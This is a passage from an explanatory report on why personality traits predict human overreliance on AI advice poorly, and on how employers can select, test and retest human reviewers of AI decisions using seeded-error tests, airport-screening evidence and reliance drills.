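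Researchers can also use the first formula in reverse to estimate a true correlation. When Hedge and colleagues did this, the correlation between two tests of holding back a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, but the correlation between the slowdowns in the arrow and Stroop tasks rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. The second relationship was therefore weak even after correcting for noise. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If an experiment with 50 people found a correlation of 0.17 and its measures had the reliabilities above, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.20 to 0.74.

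Better statistical models can help. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports good to excellent reliability for almost all of its tasks with hierarchical Bayesian models, although conventional methods had suggested poor reliability. Such models separate noise from real differences by analysing everyone's answers together. They could show more accurately how a trait relates to overreliance across a group, but they can't add much information about a candidate who has faced only four automation errors.

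Researchers could find out how much noise matters by using longer tests. A true correlation of 0.30 should appear as about 0.17 with four seeded errors, 0.21 with ten and 0.24 with 30. If the observed correlation stays near 0.05 however many errors people face, the trait has little to do with the behaviour.

### The distance from a trait to an accepted error

People who generally trust machines may be more likely to trust a particular aid, and therefore to rely on it. If the trait correlates with trust in the aid at 0.4, that trust correlates with reliance at 0.3, and the trait affects reliance in no other way, then the trait correlates with reliance at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The trait then explains only about 1.4% of the variance in reliance, even though both links are moderately strong. It probably predicts acceptance of *wrong* advice even less well, because that is a further step removed from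 the trait.

The links between traits, attitudes and behaviour are often weak. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combined the results of 104 articles. Propensity to trust correlated with trust in AI at 0.25, and trusting attitudes correlated with trusting behaviour at 0.26. Multiplying these gives an implied correlation of 0.065 between propensity to trust and behaviour, which is about 0.4% of the variance. Yu corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires but not in the measures of behaviour. If the behaviour scores had a reliability of 0.43, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour would be about 0.40, and propensity to trust would still explain only 1% of the variance in behaviour.

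Multiplying the correlations doesn't work if the trait also affects reliance other than through trust. Two correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 are compatible with any correlation between the trait and reliance from −0.75 to 0.99, so even its sign is uncertain. This is how agreeable people in the flood-barrier experiment could trust the assistant more but follow it less. In the same experiment, Yazan and colleagues measured both emotional trust and trust in the assistant's competence, and only trust in its competence was significantly related to reliance.

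People also rely on AI for reasons unrelated to trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews in which students said they distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, partly because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously, motives that a questionnaire on trust would not have measured.

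Patton collected correlations between trust and reliance that ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that making automation more accurate raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their use of it. Trust may be more closely related to how much people check the automation. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but that average comes from two experiments with 41 people in total.

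Researchers could test this account by measuring a trait in a group of people, along with their trust in the particular aid and how often they accept its errors. If the account is right, trust in the aid should correlate more strongly with accepted errors than the trait does. Seeding more errors in the aid's output would make the measure of acceptance less noisy, but the trait would still be only indirectly linked to acceptance.

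### What the trust meta-analyses measure

Employers may come across much larger correlations than these in reviews of what makes people trust AI. Yu's analysis covers factors relating to the person, the AI and the setting:

| Type of factor | Factor | Correlation with trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Attitude to technology | 0.65 |
| Person | Propensity to trust | 0.25 |
| Person | Experience with AI | 0.20 |
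| Person | Agreeableness | 0.10 |
| Person | Age | −0.01 (not significant) |
| AI system | Perceived ability | 0.70 |
| AI system | Quality of its information | 0.37 |
| AI system | Performance | 0.24 |
| Setting | Social influence | 0.57 |
| Setting | Riskiness of the task | 0.03 (not significant) |

Some of the largest correlations are between nearly identical attitudes. Believing that an AI is capable is a large part of trusting it, so a correlation of 0.70 between the two is unsurprising. The AI's performance correlated with trust at 0.36 in surveys and similar studies, but at only 0.15 in experiments.

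*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier meta-analysis of 65 articles, also found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the setting all significantly predicted trust. Some of these factors were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

None of these correlations shows who accepts an AI's errors, and some of them change when researchers measure behaviour instead of attitudes. In Yu's analysis, the AI's performance had a correlation of 0.28 with trusting attitudes but only 0.14 with trusting behaviour. Older people reported slightly less trust (−0.06) but behaved slightly more trustingly (0.13). Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.04 with attitudes and −0.12 with behaviour. These differences were not statistically significant, but the results give no reason to assume that a trait that predicts trusting attitudes will predict behaviour in the same direction.

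Yu's analysis addresses wrong advice only indirectly, through a correlation of −0.38 between trust in AI and task performance that comes from just two articles. In both, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse, and in one they also relied more on its incorrect predictions. This supports measuring trust in a particular system, but it doesn't show that a general disposition to trust would have identified the same people.

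### Situations that make people act alike

Personal traits can make little difference when a situation pushes nearly everyone towards the same behaviour. Psychologists call this a strong situation. The sepsis protocol in Hart's hospital was one, because it required staff to act on the alert whatever they thought of the software. A heavy workload could be another. Patton argues that when a task is very hard, people may have to depend on automation to keep up, whether or not they trust it. The few experiments on this in Patton's review had conflicting results.

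If a deadline raised the average overreliance rate from 50% to 90% and shrank the standard deviation between people from 20 percentage points to five, the reliability of a test with ten seeded errors would fall from 0.66 to 0.22. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.12 instead of 0.21. Even a perfect measure of the trait would be less useful, because people one standard deviation apart in susceptibility would differ by only five errors in 100.

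Strong situations may explain why no trait stood out in Anthropic's trial, where nearly everyone mostly followed the agent. But they can't explain the weak results in the medicine puzzles or the map search, where people differed widely. To separate the two cases, researchers could test the same people with and without a deadline and see whether people differ less with one.

How much people use advice also depends on what they know about the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people who made numerical estimates and then saw advice. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. The average age of a sample, its share of women and its country's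 individualism made no detectable difference. The analysis compared whole samples, so it could have missed differences between individuals within them. Still, changing how an aid is described is far easier for an employer than changing its reviewers.

### Broad traits and one narrow task

Questionnaires usually ask about machines, technology or thinking in general, while an employer wants to know what someone will do with a particular AI system. *Trust in automation*, a review of 127 studies, divides trust into three kinds, based on a person's lasting disposition, the situation, and experience with the system. A general questionnaire mainly measures disposition.

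People who accept many of an automated aid's errors on one task may not do so on another. Researchers have hardly measured how far overreliance carries over between tasks. If, for illustration, overreliance rates on any two tasks correlated at 0.2, a perfect measure of the general tendency would correlate at √0.2, or about 0.45, with behaviour on one of them and explain 20% of the variance. The rest would come from things specific to the task, such as a person's skill at it or opinion of that aid. These could keep someone's behaviour consistent for a whole session without making it predictable from their personality.

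If traits predict poorly because they are too broad, averaging behaviour across tasks should improve prediction. On the same assumption, a trait that correlates at 0.12 with behaviour on one task would correlate at about 0.23 with a person's average over ten different tasks. Using ten times as many errors from a single task would reduce noise but not have this effect, so comparing the two approaches would show whether breadth or noise was the problem. An employer hiring a reviewer for one job would gain little from the better prediction, because it applies to an average across tasks the reviewer won't be doing.

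#### Trust just before the decision

Trust in a particular aid at a particular moment seems to predict behaviour better than personal traits do. *Adjust for Trust* describes experiments in which 60 people answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If a participant disagreed with the AI on the next problem, the researchers compared what the participant did with that rating.

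Higher trust in the AI correlated with accepting more of its wrong answers, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across the three groups. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They also rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

These correlations aren't comparable with those for questionnaires because the researchers pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If a third to a half of the wrong diagnoses came when trust was high, the doctors' figures imply a correlation of only about 0.24 for single decisions, which would explain 6% of the variance. Single yes-or-no decisions are very noisy, so this is still a fairly strong result.

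Pooling also makes it unclear whether the correlation comes from lasting differences between doctors, from changes in each doctor's trust, or from both. Comparing each doctor's high-trust decisions with the same doctor's low-trust ones would separate the two effects.

Momentary trust is also hard to infer without asking people. In a separate analysis, the AI's accuracy over the previous five problems correlated at only 0.35 with people's trust, and the best of five methods for estimating trust reached 0.51. Asking people to rate their trust didn't seem to make them accept more wrong answers. They accepted about 35% of wrong answers when they had to give ratings and 37% when they didn't. But an employer can't collect these ratings until someone has started using the aid, and many reviewers don't learn whether each decision was right.

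### Similar participants and small samples

Researchers will find only weak correlations if their participants barely differ in the trait. If a sample has half the normal spread in a trait, a correlation of 0.30 falls to about 0.16. The Psychonomic Society's *Reproducible studies may not generate reliable individual differences* makes a similar point about tasks, where scores vary little when participants are highly alike. The people who answered science questions in *Adjust for Trust* all had degrees, lived in Britain or the United States and had near-perfect approval ratings from earlier online studies.

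Traits may predict little partly because study participants are too alike. Testing more varied people would show how much this matters, but the existing evidence suggests it isn't the main reason. Even in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country sample, differences in AI background were associated with only small differences in behaviour for most people. Candidates for a specialist job are also often alike, because they have had the same training and passed the same exams. A trait will therefore probably predict less among radiologists applying for a job than among the general public.

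Small experiments that test many traits explain why findings contradict each other better than they explain why the correlations are weak. If a team tests ten traits in 50 people, and each trait truly correlates with overreliance at 0.12, each has about a 13% chance of reaching statistical significance. The team will probably report one or two traits, and the next team will probably report different ones. A correlation must be at least 0.28 to be significant in a sample that small, so the reported correlations will be more than twice the true value.

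Chance differences between samples push correlations up about as often as down, so they don't lower the average. Selective publication of significant results would raise it, and if so, larger experiments should find smaller correlations. An experiment would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.12 between a single trait and automation bias.

### Why some recent effects are larger

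Some experiments from 2026 report much stronger relationships. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust in an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, explaining 18% of the variance. People who trusted the system less also tended to use the evidence behind its advice more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

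The questionnaire asked about the system people were using, so it was much more closely tied to the particular decision than a measure of a general trait would be. It measured people's opinion of one AI, which could change with a different AI. The outcome measure also counted agreement with both correct and incorrect advice.

Shaw and Nave's experiments produced large odds ratios for fluid intelligence and trust, but the task resembled the reasoning test, and participants rated their trust after the task.

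These results fit the idea that a measure predicts behaviour better when it covers a similar subject and is taken at about the same time. They would be stronger evidence for choosing reviewers by their traits if the researchers had measured a general trait and, weeks later, counted the errors people accepted on an unrelated task.

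## Choosing human reviewers of AI decisions

An employer can choose reviewers who are less likely to accept wrong advice, even without knowing why people differ. It should first decide which errors matter and how serious each one is, then list measures that might predict them. Next it should test candidates on examples of the real task that contain planted errors, set a cut-off score, compare the scores with later performance, and retest the people it hires.

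No published study seems to have followed the work of reviewers hired for their resistance to wrong advice. The closest evidence comes from airport security and air traffic control.

### Deciding what each error costs

A reviewer who rarely accepts incorrect advice may also reject a lot of correct advice. Suppose an aid is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases. Reviewer A accepts 90% of its correct advice and 60% of its incorrect advice, while reviewer B accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice.

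| | Right advice rejected (of 900) | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| B | 270 | 30 | 300 |

B would do better on a test that counted only accepted errors, even though B makes twice as many errors overall. B accepts 30 fewer wrong answers than A but rejects 180 more right ones. B is therefore the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true in cancer screening, where accepting a wrong answer might mean missing a tumour and rejecting a right one might mean an unnecessary test. It is less likely to be true for software that sorts customer complaints.

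The break-even point also depends on the aid's accuracy. If A and B kept the same acceptance rates, it would rise from six to about 13 with a 95% accurate aid and fall to about 1.6 with a 70% accurate one. Testers therefore need to reweight their results to match the share of wrong advice reviewers will see on the job. In a test where 30% of the advice was wrong, B would look better than A even if an accepted error did only twice as much harm as a rejected right answer.

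Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate how well people detect an AI's errors from how readily they report them. By the earlier formulas for sensitivity and criterion, A has a d′ of 1.03 and B has a d′ of 1.05, so they are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but B is more reluctant to accept any advice. A manager might be able to make A behave like B by asking A to be more sceptical, which is cheaper than hiring someone else.

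A better reviewer than A or B would accept 90% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice. That person would make 120 errors and do at least as well as both on each kind of error. To find such people, an employer has to measure both kinds, which researchers often don't do. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance.

Langer and colleagues point out that testing whether people notice unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Unfairness may also not show in a single case, so Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish reviewers who correct individual outputs from people who look for patterns across days or weeks of data. An employer hiring someone to correct individual outputs shouldn't reject a candidate for missing a bias that shows only across many cases.

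### Choosing what to test

Promising measures include accuracy on the task without the aid, how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and how they respond to deliberately planted errors. A questionnaire is easy to add, but it should affect hiring only if it improves on the other measures' predictions for that job.

Airport security has some of the best-documented tests of this kind. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test shows applicants 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags for four seconds each. Half the bags contain a gun or a knife, which most people can recognise without training. The test measures how well applicants cope with cluttered bags, overlapping objects and unusual viewing angles, an ability that training only partly improves.

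*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) compared 101 screeners hired using this test with 453 hired without it. After about a year in the job, the first group did better on a different test, which also included explosives, chemicals and other banned items. The hiring method explained 7% of the variance in scores after adjusting for age and experience.

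It is hard to know how much of this difference the selection test caused. Before the adjustment, the hiring method explained about 28% of the variance, judging from the reported statistics. But the screeners hired with the test were 35 years old on average and 30% were women, while the others were 49 years old on average and 69% were women. Those hired with the test also had about one year of experience, while the others had two to 26 years. Because the two groups' experience did not overlap, no statistical adjustment could fully separate its effect from that of the hiring method.

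The screeners' everyday work provides more direct evidence. Airport software projects fictional threats into images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them, much like a seeded-error test. Among 86 screeners, scores on the object-recognition test correlated at 0.41 with 17 months of these records, explaining about 17% of the variance. The test with the wider range of banned items correlated more strongly, at 0.54, but it measures knowledge that most applicants wouldn't have yet.

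CASRA (2020), which makes the object-recognition test, states that screeners selected with it perform better on the job. The comparison by Hardmeier and colleagues doesn't establish this, because they did not yet have job records for the group hired with the test.

A shorter test may also work. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave US airport officers 72 simulated bags on a tablet. Officers who did better were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. In a 2017 poster on the same work, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed that two of them co-owned a company that aims to predict and assess screening performance, so an independent replication would be useful.

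In *Examining Predictors of Visual Search Success in Transportation Security Officers*, a study of 375 US security officers, the strongest predictors of accuracy were again measures taken from the task itself, namely how fast and how consistently officers searched. Spatial ability also helped predict accuracy among the officers who screen for prohibited items. Other traits correlated with performance but did not significantly improve the prediction.

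These studies support testing people on a sample of the job, but they measured how well people find threats, not whether they resist a machine's wrong advice. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has come closer to testing that. *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* (Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues, 2015) describes a test meant to find people who will detect system errors in time and take over when automation fails. *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour* (Hasse and Bruder) compares the eye movements of applicants for air traffic controller training with a model of good monitoring.

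In one version of DLR's simulation, the automation never failed while applicants were monitoring it. Their eye movements could show whether they looked in the right places, but not whether they would have caught an error. DLR says it aims to use eye tracking successfully in selection.

### Setting a cut-off and estimating the gain

The benefit of selection depends on how much candidates differ, how well the test predicts their behaviour, and how many of them the employer can turn away. If the two measures have a straight-line relationship, the average overreliance rate of the people hired is

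average of all candidates − (correlation × average test score of those hired × standard deviation)

Test scores are measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, and a higher score means lower susceptibility. Suppose candidates accept 50% of wrong advice on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the employer hires the top-scoring fifth of candidates, their average score will be 1.40.

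A questionnaire might correlate at 0.26 with people's true overreliance rates, which is what a true correlation of 0.30 becomes when the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.77. Hiring by questionnaire would then lower the average rate to

50 − (0.26 × 1.40 × 20) ≈ 43%

Assuming a correlation of 0.50, a seeded-error test would lower it to 36%. A test with ten seeded errors would correlate at about 0.81 with a person's true rate under test conditions, but people may behave differently at work, where they have deadlines and aren't trying to impress an employer.

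Either method achieves much less if the employer has to hire most of the people who apply:

| Share of candidates hired | Average overreliance with questionnaire | Average overreliance with seeded-error test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring fifth | 43% | 36% |
| Best-scoring half | 46% | 42% |
| Best-scoring nine-tenths | 49% | 48% |

If a team handled 10,000 cases a year and the aid was wrong in 1,000 of them, using the seeded-error test to hire the best fifth of applicants would prevent about 140 accepted errors a year, and using the questionnaire would prevent about 70. Preventing 70 errors could still justify a five-minute questionnaire, provided that applicants answered honestly and the people hired didn't reject correct advice more often.

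These are averages, and the employer would still misjudge many individuals. About one in five people hired with the seeded-error test, and more than one in three hired with the questionnaire, would accept more wrong advice than the average candidate.

An expensive test can be worthwhile when a bad choice would have serious consequences. According to *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, the US military was more willing to use costly and cumbersome equipment to select pilots in the Second World War because it had to train so many quickly. One popular test closely simulated an aircraft's stick and rudder.

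The cut-off score should reflect the total harm from both kinds of error at the aid's real accuracy. Some candidates will fall on the wrong side of it by chance, so those who score close to it should take a second version of the test.

### Comparing scores with later work

An employer can check how well the test predicted people's work only for those it hired, who all scored above the cut-off. If the test correlated at 0.50 with overreliance among all candidates, the correlation among the best-scoring fifth would be only about 0.26. The employer would need roughly 115 hires for an 80% chance of detecting that smaller correlation, and with fewer might wrongly conclude that the test was useless.

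It would be better to try the test on existing reviewers before using it to hire anyone. If they varied as much as applicants do, about 30 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.50. Noise in the measure of their job performance would raise the number of reviewers needed.

To measure job performance, the employer could plant errors in real work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this with AI. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients and deliberately includes a small but important medical mistake in about one email in a thousand. The email system blocks any faulty reply a doctor tries to send, and the hospital then tells doctors what they missed.

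At that rate, a doctor who handled 50 emails a day would face one planted error every 20 working days. Ten errors would take 200 working days, so the drills would measure one person's overreliance slowly, but they could measure a whole department's sooner.

Hunter and colleagues count a person as passing a drill only if they report every error. That is too strict for judging individuals, because someone who accepts only 20% of wrong advice would miss at least one of ten planted errors about 89% of the time. An employer should instead compare how often each person accepts wrong advice, and include correct advice in the drill to see whether people are rejecting everything.

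Drills could also do harm. Staff might become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of the drills to staff afterwards. Where a planted error would be too dangerous, as in nuclear command, they recommend running drills only in training. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce overreliance, but report no results.

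### Retesting reviewers

Because of regression to the mean, people hired for their high scores will usually score lower if they take the test again. With a test reliability of 0.66, a group that averaged 1.40 standard deviations above the other candidates should average about 0.92 on a retest, even if nobody has changed. A manager who didn't expect this might think the job had made the reviewers complacent.

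Prior knowledge of the test can also distort candidates' scores. Someone who has heard that it contains many planted errors may reject far more advice than they would at work. Penalising candidates for rejecting correct advice discourages this, and a large pool of cases makes it harder to memorise the answers. The employer can give everyone a practice round to reduce the advantage of having taken a similar test before.

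A reviewer's old test score becomes less informative when the model changes, because the new model may fail on different cases and at a different rate. After a major update, the employer should collect some of the new model's real mistakes and test reviewers on them. The old scores may still predict how well reviewers catch these mistakes, but the employer should check that before relying on the scores.

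Reviewers may change too. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, because they get less practice at the task. A retest should therefore include some cases without the aid. If a reviewer's unaided accuracy has fallen, telling them to trust the aid less won't restore it.

### Fairness and the law

A small difference between groups' average scores can become a large difference in who gets hired. If one group's scores average half a standard deviation below another's, and both follow a bell curve, a cut-off that 20% of the higher-scoring group pass will admit only 9% of the lower-scoring group. A traditional American rule of thumb treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and in this example the lower-scoring group's rate is less than half of the other's.

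Hardmeier and colleagues' two groups of screeners differed in age and sex. Without knowing who applied in each period, nobody can tell whether the test, the recruitment campaign or something else caused the difference. Employers should therefore record who applies as well as who passes.

In many countries, employers can break discrimination law by using a test that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if the test treats everyone alike. EU law allows employers to treat people differently by age only if they have a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. American federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, although some appeals courts have ruled that job applicants can't use it to challenge a neutral hiring practice. State laws may give more protection.

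An employer in the EU could cite the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers as a reason for testing, but would still need evidence that the test measured competence at the job. A sample of the real work is easier to defend than a general test of working memory, on which older people tend to score lower. Time limits need particular care, because four seconds per image may be fair for screeners who have only that long at a busy checkpoint, but not for reviewers who can take several minutes over each case. Employers may also have to adapt the test for disabled candidates.

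An employer that used AI to score candidates for reviewer roles would also need a competent reviewer for that system, because the AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers who use such systems, including what information the human overseer receives about each case and how much AI literacy that person needs.

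### Selection compared with the alternatives

It makes most sense to select reviewers for abilities that are hard to teach and train them in knowledge they can acquire. New airport screeners can learn what a bomb looks like in an X-ray image, but training helps them less to pick objects out of a cluttered bag. In a study of 5,717 screeners that Chavaillaz and colleagues cite, detection improved quickly over roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that. European rules require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months.

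Suppose an employer wants ten reviewers and gives 50 candidates a three-hour seeded-error test. That takes 150 hours of candidates' time, enough to give ten untested recruits 15 hours of training each. To match the test, the training would have to lower the recruits' acceptance of wrong advice by 14 percentage points without making them reject correct advice more often. Nobody seems to have compared selection and training directly. Unlike selection, training can also help existing staff when there are no jobs to fill.

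An employer could also assign cases according to each reviewer's strengths. Suppose the aid is 95% accurate on 800 easy cases and 70% accurate on 200 hard ones, and accepting a wrong answer costs three times as much as rejecting a right one. If reviewers A and B accept the same shares of advice on easy and hard cases, the results would be:

| Who reviews | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total cost |
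|---|---|---|---|
| A takes every case | 90 | 60 | 270 |
| B takes every case | 270 | 30 | 360 |
| A takes easy cases, B takes hard ones | 118 | 42 | 244 |

Dividing the cases between the reviewers works better than giving them all to either one, because B's scepticism is most useful where the aid is often wrong. But the employer would have to know in advance which cases the aid was likely to get wrong. There is little evidence on how well this division works with real reviewers. *Human Factors Engineering at the Transportation Security Administration* describes a proposal for airport officers to specialise in image analysis or dealing with passengers, but this divides people by task rather than by how they respond to an aid.

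Changing how an aid presents its advice could help existing reviewers. In an exploratory analysis by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliers under time pressure got 70% of hard puzzles right when they saw the advice after giving their own answer, compared with 55% when they saw it immediately. Others did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice, so delaying it for everyone would have wasted time. *Adjust for Trust* proposes adapting the help to a person's current trust in the AI, which may suit people whose reliance varies from case to case.

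Employers can also automate less of the task. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) simulated air traffic control in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* and found that when the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people with a lower degree of automation resolved it faster.

Adding a second reviewer might prevent more errors than carefully selecting one. If two ordinary reviewers each accepted half of all wrong advice, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same error 25% of the time, compared with the 36% expected from one reviewer chosen with the seeded-error test. In practice, both would probably miss many of the same difficult errors, so the gain would be smaller. Two reviewers would also raise more objections to correct advice. If each independently rejected 10% of it, at least one would object to 19%, and someone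 would have to settle those cases.

The second reviewer needs to work independently. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

Choosing reviewers carefully won't make up for a job in which they can't act on what they notice. Gaube and colleagues say reviewers need, among other things, relevant information, the authority to intervene and a practical way to do so. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful decisions. If reviewers have 20 seconds for a check that takes two minutes, the employer should give them more time before looking for different reviewers.
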